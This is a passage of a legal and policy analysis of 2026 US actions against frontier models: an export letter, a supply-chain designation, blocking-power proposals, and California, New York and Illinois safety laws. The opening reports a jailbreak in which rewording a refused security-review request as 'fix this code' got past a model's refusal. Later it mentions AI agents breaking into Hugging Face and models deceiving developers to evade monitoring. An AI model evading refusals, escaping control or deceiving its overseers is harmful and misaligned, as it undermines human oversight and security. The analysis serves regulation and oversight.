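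Anthropic also showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. According to CEPA's summary of her findings, the researchers had taken open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to "fix this code", and it did. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders make this kind of request every day.

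Anthropic had an obvious commercial motive and chose its own reviewer. But its claims are specific, and anyone with the prompts could check them on the other models, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no technical details. Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, known vulnerabilities, while its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit code. The episode probably showed a real gap in the safeguards, but one that gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. No independent body had to decide whether that was so before two models went offline. CAISI researchers did test the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong.

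### How an export letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes lists of items and destinations, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence.

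BIS can also write privately to a single company to say it now needs a licence for a particular export. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before it issued a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Wilfully breaking the controls can be punished by up to 20 years in prison, which helps to explain why Anthropic complied with the directive before arguing against it.

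Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. That provision fits the order poorly, because Lutnick barred every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons.

The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is the better fit because it isn't limited to particular countries and expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies only to technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with public comment. A judge would have had to ask whether that process had ever covered a model like Fable 5.

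Both provisions also require an export. This can mean sending an item abroad or making a "deemed export", which is releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats a deemed export as an export to that person's home country. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card may see technology that a colleague on a work visa may not.

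"Release" has a fairly narrow meaning. Someone releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals how it works, or by passing on the information in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified the item for which Fable 5 was necessary.

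### Weights, answers and access

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights. A company that copies them to a server abroad has exported the technology, and showing them to a foreign employee probably counts as a release. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added unpublished weights to the control list for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so by June 2026 officials had no listed control to apply to weights.

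An order covering only the weights would have let every Fable 5 customer keep access and applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein observes that some of those researchers might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

A model's answers can also be controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that information that helps someone build a restricted item is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it. The Law Reform Institute researchers who wrote the article asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about defence equipment. An expert in the separate arms export regulations helped assess the answers. Every model gave information that those regulations would probably control in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything from the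 answers, so they could not tell how accurate the information was.

Under the same analysis, the company hosting the model is the exporter and can be liable even if a user tricked the model. An answer that repeats public information is exempt, but one that combines scattered facts into new instructions may not be. Much of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 concerned known vulnerabilities, so it is a poor example of controlled technology. A working attack on an undiscovered flaw would be a better example.

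This theory would justify a ban on certain kinds of answers, but it would not by itself justify barring a Canadian lawyer from drafting contracts with Fable 5. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the two models, not any category of answers.

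The hardest claim to defend is that using a hosted model is itself an export. A user types a question and receives a reply without seeing the weights or source code. Lawyers have raised four main objections to the claim.

BIS has long treated cloud software as a service. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied heavily on these opinions, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

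The regulations also distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. Giving object code to a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. Commerce might reply that foreign companies can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a release, it shouldn't make access to a chatbot one. That analogy covers only foreign users in the United States, because shipping object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation is a serious concern, but it would justify action against accounts that send enormous numbers of questions, which most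 foreign customers don't do.

Published software is also generally exempt. The essay calls this a plausible way out for Anthropic, but the argument looks fairly weak for a hosted model like Fable 5, which users could neither download nor pass on. It is much stronger for weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. If the exemption applies to them, export law gives officials little power over open releases.

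The last objection rests on the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Its supporters were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting advanced American chips through the cloud. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is only moderate evidence of that, since one chamber sometimes passes a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. But in the tobacco case the Supreme Court gave weight to what Congress had done, and a company challenging another such letter would certainly cite the bill.

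A baseline should give each part of this power its own probability of being upheld in court. That probability is perhaps 90% for a control on unpublished weights, perhaps 70% for a narrow control on dangerous answers, and perhaps one in three for an order against all foreign access to a hosted model. The last figure would be lower if judges did not usually defer to the government on national security.

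### The lawsuit that ended early

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers, asked a federal judge in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also had employees in Canada.

Legion had few grounds for a challenge because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary rules of judicial review. A judge cannot strike down an export letter merely because it is arbitrary, so a challenger has to show instead that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion therefore argued that no statute authorized the order. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great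 economic and political importance. Four months earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in a case that involved the doctrine.

Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of those lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has answered that question, and a future case could easily end without a ruling too, because a government that lifts an order within weeks will usually avoid one.

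### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon had already used a different power against Anthropic, in a dispute over contract terms. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these facts and notes that the threats were inconsistent, since the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

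Anthropic continued to refuse, and in early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or tamper with a system. The second, section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses the broader term "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

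Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the case about the first statute. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand and had not shown that it met the definition of a supply-chain risk. She wrote that invoking national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and it had retreated from the memorandum's main point, that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon had installed them.

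On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's conduct mattered rather than its motives. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

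CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling turns ordinary licence terms into a security threat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason for a label that also stops other contractors from using the product in their work for the Pentagon.

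On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

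The designation does not let officials stop a release. The Justice Department told the California court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Such a label would hardly affect a developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon or its contractors. The case still affects the baseline, because companies now know that they can lose defence work over a usage restriction written for safety reasons, at least until the full court rules.

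### Proposals for a power to block

A few days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a power much like the one officials then used against his company. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it presented "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

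In September, Senate negotiators led by Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a similar power. Their draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported that the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have, and that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Whoever runs the tests will largely decide which models get blocked, so the draft could turn out to be strict or very mild depending on who is chosen.

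Rasser, a technology policy specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, has published a more detailed plan. A new agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If somebody later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then order temporary measures, followed by a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and companies could go to court.

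Under Rasser's proposal, a narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. In June, the agency would have had to examine the evidence and choose between Sacks's account of the jailbreak and Anthropic's. That would be difficult to do in 72 hours with the government's current staff. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

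| Measure | Who decides | Standard | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | Commerce secretary | National security risk, with no published test | No notice; very limited court review |
| Supply-chain designation | Defense secretary | Risk of sabotage or manipulation of a product | Immediate in urgent cases; petition to the D.C. Circuit |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government, with the testing body unsettled | Model judged unsafe | Challenge in federal court |
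| Amodei's June proposal | Government, after outside assessment | Unacceptable risks | Safeguards against arbitrary decisions |
| Rasser's agency | Independent agency | Threat confirmed by independent testing | Written findings, deadlines and court review |

The last three would give the government a new power, because they would apply to a model regardless of who was using it and would not require officials to find an export. They would also limit how officials could use that power. The supply-chain law gives a company 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The export letter came with no comparable right, although it affected Anthropic's customers far more.

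Two other bills are narrower. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over hosted access but would not require it to publish a test for using that authority on a model. The Act would either create much of the power Lutnick lacked or mostly confirm the power he already had, depending on whether a court would have upheld his order. Either way, it would not address the complaint that the government acted suddenly and without showing its evidence.

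Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an imminent or catastrophic emergency. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) supports the idea by citing July's break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents roamed the internet for four days. Requiring companies to have a switch is different from giving the government power to use it. For hosted models, the duty would largely formalise existing practice, since Anthropic took only hours to shut down Fable 5. It would demand more of companies that run large teams of agents inside their own networks, where the July failure began. A developer that published its weights could not comply, so the duty might effectively prohibit open releases unless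 the bill made an exception.

### Would a statute be redundant?

The events of June seem to show that a new blocking power would be unnecessary. Officials who wanted two models offline sent a letter, and the models were offline that night, without a new agency or a hearing. Other companies evidently noticed. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order, a second developer announced that it was limiting its newest models to trusted partners at the government's request, and according to CEPA, OpenAI held back its most advanced model.

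Even an unlawful letter can have this effect for a while. Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation on 9 March and did not get Lin's final judgment until 27 August. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but even a few weeks offline can cost a company a lot. In an emergency lasting a month or so, the government has considerably more power over hosted models in practice than in law.

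But the June order shut down access completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners. Export law let Lutnick bar foreigners, and Americans lost access as a side effect. A developer that verified every customer's nationality could obey an identical order and keep serving all its American customers, including criminals. Developers now have a reason to build such checks, so the government could lose some of this power within a year or two without any change in the law.

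Export law also doesn't cover several dangers that worry legislators. It does little about published weights. It cannot stop a company's American employees from using a risky model internally, or stop the company from training a more dangerous one. It also doesn't help when the threat comes from the model's own behaviour, as at Hugging Face, since no foreign customer was involved.

The strongest defence of relying on the existing power is that emergencies are unpredictable and a detailed procedure would slow officials down. Rasser's 72-hour review addresses this, but it assumes the agency already knows the model from earlier testing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues, however, that the June order showed other countries that Washington can cut off American AI without warning or explanation, which gives them a reason to build their own. It also objects that GPT-5.5 had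 the same weakness and faced no controls. Officials would find such selective treatment harder to defend if they had to publish a standard.

A blocking statute would partly duplicate existing power over a hosted model that officials want offline for a few weeks, and would mostly add new power in other cases. If it included the usual sentence preserving agencies' existing authority, which is harmless in most bills, the Commerce Department could skip the statute's requirements for evidence, deadlines and an appeal by sending another letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to say that the new procedure is the only way to block a model on these grounds.

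## What the California, New York and Illinois laws add

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly require developers to publish a document describing how they deal with catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They don't give officials the power to stop a release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom described the California law as a blueprint for other states. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied its main definitions almost word for word.

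Most of the duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The deaths in *Garcia* and *Raine* fall outside this definition, so the frontier statutes leave such cases to general law. The duties also apply only above the computation threshold, so a developer that reached the same capabilities with 9 × 10^25 operations would owe none of them for that model.

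### Dates and baselines

Only California's law is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), a copy of New York's statute checked in November, still shows that date. Latham & Watkins (2026) dates Governor Pritzker's signing of the Illinois Act to 7 July instead of 6 July, but the Act sets its own dates, so the difference doesn't change when it applies.

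Illinois postponed its framework and outside audit requirements to 2028, but not the report that developers must publish with each new model. During 2027 a large developer must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. California's law does require a framework from the developers it covers.

How much a provision adds depends on what the law already required. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, no American statute covered frontier models. SB 53 was in force by the time Hochul signed the RAISE amendment in March 2026, and Illinois legislators acted later. The table compares each law with the law as it stood just before enactment. Its New York and Illinois column assumes a developer that SB 53 already covers, as it does practically every large American developer.

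| Provision | California | New York and Illinois | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Formalised practice for the major developers, new duty for others | Restated duty | The major developers published frameworks by choice, and by 2026 SB 53 required them |
| Follow the framework | New duty and new power | Restated duty, with a new power for each attorney general | Before SB 53, a company could depart from its framework if it deceived nobody |
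| Publish a report with each new model | Mostly formalised practice | Restated duty; Illinois adds a machine-readable format | Major developers already published such reports, though sometimes late |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | New duty | New duty, though the same summary should serve | No state agency received these before SB 53 |
| Report critical safety incidents | New duty | New duty, because the deadline is much shorter | No general law required reports on a model's behaviour |
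| Protect employees who raise concerns | Restated duty for reports of lawbreaking, new duty for other dangers | Illinois: mostly restated duty. New York: no provision | Older employment law already covered much of this |
| Hire an outside auditor | No provision | Illinois: new duty. New York: no provision | Neither law nor common practice required a compliance audit |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a fee | No provision | New duty | No state kept a register of frontier developers |
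| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Restated duty towards customers and investors, new duty elsewhere | Restated duty | General law protects buyers and investors, not every audience |
| Pay civil penalties | New power | New power | Each attorney general gains a claim that did not exist before |
| Obey further rules from the supervising office | No provision | New York: new power | No other state agency may add reporting duties in this way |

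The penalties apply only to large developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model past the threshold must still publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but none of the three penalty sections mentions such companies. This gap could matter for a well-funded laboratory with few customers.

Attorneys general in all three states can seek penalties from a large developer for the same conduct. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. From 2028, breaking one framework promise could cost a developer up to $3 million in total, and a repeat up to $7 million. The $7 million is 1.4% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

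The New York and Illinois Acts provide that they create no private right to sue. California's SB 53 has no such clause and provides only that the attorney general alone may recover the penalty. A private plaintiff might therefore try to enforce SB 53 through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which the California Supreme Court has allowed for other statutes that give individuals no right to sue. The plaintiff would have to show lost money or property, which few could do.

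### A framework whose content the developer chooses

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The statute sets no threshold and names no test or safeguard. A company could write that a senior executive decides each case on its merits, and California's attorney general would have little to object to. The New York State Senate (2026) text is somewhat stricter because it requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives a judge a reason to reject a one-line answer.

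In both states' findings, legislators state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and that the problem was inconsistent reporting. The publication requirement therefore formalises existing practice for those companies.

The duty to follow the framework adds more. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen until its testers approve the safeguards, then releases one without their approval. In 2025, the attorney general would have had to show that the broken promise misled customers. Since January 2026, departing from the framework has itself been a violation.

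This gives lawyers a reason to draft loosely, because a vague promise is much harder to break than a precise one, and other plaintiffs could use proof of a breach even if the penalty were trivial. The developer can also amend the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, a company whose model had failed its own test could change the test, release the model the next day and explain the change three weeks later. A judge might instead hold the company to the published version until a new one replaced it, since the duty is to comply with a published framework. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

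Even on the lenient reading, the company must have a framework and, if it weakens that framework, give reasons that are not misleading. General deception law did not require any of this from a company that made no promises or openly withdrew the ones it had made.

### Misleading statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. Much of this was already illegal. A company that falsely told customers it had run a safety test would have broken California's consumer statutes in 2025, and telling investors the same thing would have broken securities law.

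SB 53's ban on false statements reaches further than consumer law because it applies no matter who hears the statement. Consumer law protects the public as buyers, so it would be hard to use against a false assurance in a letter to a state senator or a confidential filing. SB 53 covers both, as well as remarks to journalists. It also covers exaggeration, so a developer that invented dangers to make its model sound impressive would violate it.

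California's older consumer law is stricter than SB 53 in one respect. It generally does not excuse an honest mistake, whereas SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The state's main consumer statutes allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which add up quickly when a judge counts every customer who saw a claim. For a sentence in a technical report that few customers read, the total would be very small, and SB 53's $1 million maximum allows a larger penalty.

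A developer could argue that the First Amendment limits a state's power to regulate what a company says in public debate about AI risk. The argument would be stronger for forecasts and opinions than for a claim about which tests the company ran. The good-faith exemption probably reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

A year before SB 53, SB 1047 contained a much weaker rule. It would have barred false or materially misleading statements about a developer's safety protocol only where they already violated another provision of state law, so it merely restated an existing duty. SB 53 dropped that condition, which made its version partly new.

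New York's general law was changing at the same time. According to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026), Hochul also signed a measure that expanded the attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. That measure is chapter 94 of that year's laws, and the RAISE amendment is chapter 96. The RAISE Act's ban, which begins in January, will therefore add less than it would have to the law as it stood in 2025.

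### Incident reports

Some published comparisons give Illinois's deadline for reporting an incident as 72 hours, and others as 15 days. The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly sets it at 72 hours. The amendment filed on 11 May 2026 had the same deadline, so the error does not come from that draft. Fifteen days is California's deadline, probably carried over because the two laws are so alike.

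| | Ordinary deadline | When the time starts | Imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours |

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred. California gives them 15 days, and a developer there can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident while its engineers are still investigating. In practice, a developer covered by all three laws will work to the 72-hour deadline. The 24-hour report for emergencies goes to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, which may not be the office that runs the scheme.

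The four kinds of reportable incident are theft of or tampering with weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. No injuries were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would have depended on whether the agents had deceived it and whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could reasonably have advised OpenAI that no report was due.

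Earlier drafts would very probably have covered it. SB 1047 and New York State Legislature's *A. 6453*, the RAISE Act as introduced, both counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if that showed an increased risk of critical harm. The narrower list spares developers from reporting every oddity in a laboratory, but the agencies may not hear of near misses. California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports about models below the threshold, and members of the public can file reports in all three states.

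Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. But developers must explain in their framework how they assess internal risk, so one that promised regular assessments and stopped making them would breach its framework.

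In all three states, a developer can meet its incident-reporting duties by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal scheme satisfies the whole Act, but the scheme must also require independent audits.

### Employees, auditors and filings

Before SB 53, California employers could not punish an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believed to be a violation of law. This protection did not cover reports of dangerous but lawful conduct. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047,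 *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. But the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on the older law, which is now more useful because a developer that breaks its framework commits a violation that any employee can report.

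Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected every employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's new whistleblower rule for frontier developers covers fewer people and fewer dangers. Legislators also amended the Whistleblower Act to protect reports of violations of the new frontier law, although it already protected reports of violations of any state law. The frontier law's additions to these protections are an anonymous reporting channel and notices to staff.

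The Illinois audit is the largest new duty in any of the three laws. Every year a large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether it has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reporting. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The firm must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It checks the developer against the developer's own framework, so a clean report would mean that the developer had kept its promises, which could be modest. Six companies promised independent audits only in September, when they signed the White House accord, so the duty was new in July but would look partly like formalised practice if Illinois passed it today.

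The filings in New York and Illinois add little information about safety, but they give the state a contact and the names of the company's owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. The difference makes sense because federal securities law already requires large shareholders of public companies to disclose their stakes. Developers must renew the filings every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

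### What legislators removed

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the final amendments to SB 53 lists Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both backed SB 1047, among the bill's sources. The provisions that Wiener and these groups gave up between the two bills are evidence of which requirements developers expected to be burdensome.

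| Provision | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as introduced | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No | From 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Duties on providers of computing power | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Employee protections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
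| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model | $1 million | 5% of the cost of the computing power used to train all the developer's frontier models | $1 million | $1 million |

As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have allowed a penalty for a first violation of 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, or $50 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion. The New York State Legislature replaced the percentage with a flat $10 million, and the amended Act allows $1 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. The compromise took most of its wording from California's law but kept several provisions of the lawmakers'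 version.

Illinois kept its audit requirement but changed it before enactment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) would have started audits in January 2027 and let the state read the auditor's report with only the redactions that federal law requires. Under the enacted text, audits start a year later, and developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from the state's copy and forbid auditors to take notes or remove documents. Legislators also added the rules on auditors' financial independence and competence, which the May amendment lacked.

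Some of the provisions that were removed would have added little. Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which reflects the version Hochul first signed, no longer lists the employee section. New York's labour law has protected workers who report a substantial and specific danger to the public since 2022, so employees lost fairly little when the section was removed. The shutdown rule would also have added little, because a developer that hosts a model can already switch it off, although SB 1047 would have required the ability to stop training as well.

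The rule on computing power had no such equivalent. SB 1047 would have required operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, enough to pass the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days, to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to cut off those customers' computing.

### Did SB 1047 restate tort law?

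The 2024 dispute over SB 1047 was largely about what the law already required. The bill's central provisions would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Wiener and other supporters argued that developers already had this obligation. California's Civil Code has made people responsible for a lack of ordinary care since 1872, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed that section as existing law when it analysed the bill. Opponents, including Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the bill would create new liability, especially for what other people did with a published model. OpenAI also opposed it, mainly because it wanted the federal government to set the rules.

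Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both chambers passed, a court deciding whether a developer had been careful would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. A jury in an ordinary negligence case would consider much the same evidence. The bill gave victims no new right to sue and left their existing claims alone.

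The text also went beyond tort law in several ways. One clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. As worded, the clause depended on the risk rather than the developer's care, so a careful developer that misjudged a model could have broken it. Courts could also have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid paying, and contracts that shifted liability to users would have been void. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

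The state could also have sued before anyone was hurt, which a negligence plaintiff cannot do. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction over any violation, such as an inadequate protocol. Under the passed text, penalties required either bodily harm or property damage, with no minimum, or a violation that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". *Guide to SB 1047*, by the commentator thezvi, is slightly too narrow in saying that only violations leading to critical harm could bring a fine and that the remedy otherwise was an injunction.

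The power in SB 1047 would have been new, but it built on an existing one. California's attorney general can already seek injunctions against public nuisances and unlawful business practices and, unlike private plaintiffs, does not have to prove lost money. However, someone trying to stop a release on those grounds would have to persuade a judge that the release was unlawful, which is the difficulty facing the nonprofits that sued in November 2026. SB 1047 would have supplied a rule for deciding whether a release was unlawful.

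Opponents were right that the bill covered other people's modifications. The developer's duties extended to "derivatives", including unmodified copies and copies that somebody else had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer might be liable in tort for foreseeable changes to published weights, but no court had said so, and the bill would have removed most of that doubt. The passed text does not support two other common objections. It did not prohibit open release, because the shutdown rule applied only to models and copies that the developer controlled. It also did not apply to start-ups unless they spent more than $100 million on training a model or more than $10 million on fine-tuning one.

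Some of the opponents' complaints were accurate about earlier versions of the bill. One version would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, a heavier obligation than reasonable care. In July 2024, Anthropic also asked legislators to narrow the provisions allowing enforcement before harm occurred. In August, legislators narrowed those provisions and changed the standard to reasonable care. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

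The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Assembly passed the final text 48 to 16, and the Senate then approved it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, Newsom did not take a side on tort law. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computation threshold, so he probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered.

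SB 53 still refers to the old duty in its findings, where legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's legislators included the same sentence. It imposes no obligation, but an injured plaintiff's lawyer could quote it to a judge deciding whether a developer owed strangers a duty of care.

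## Does turning a promise into a duty change anything

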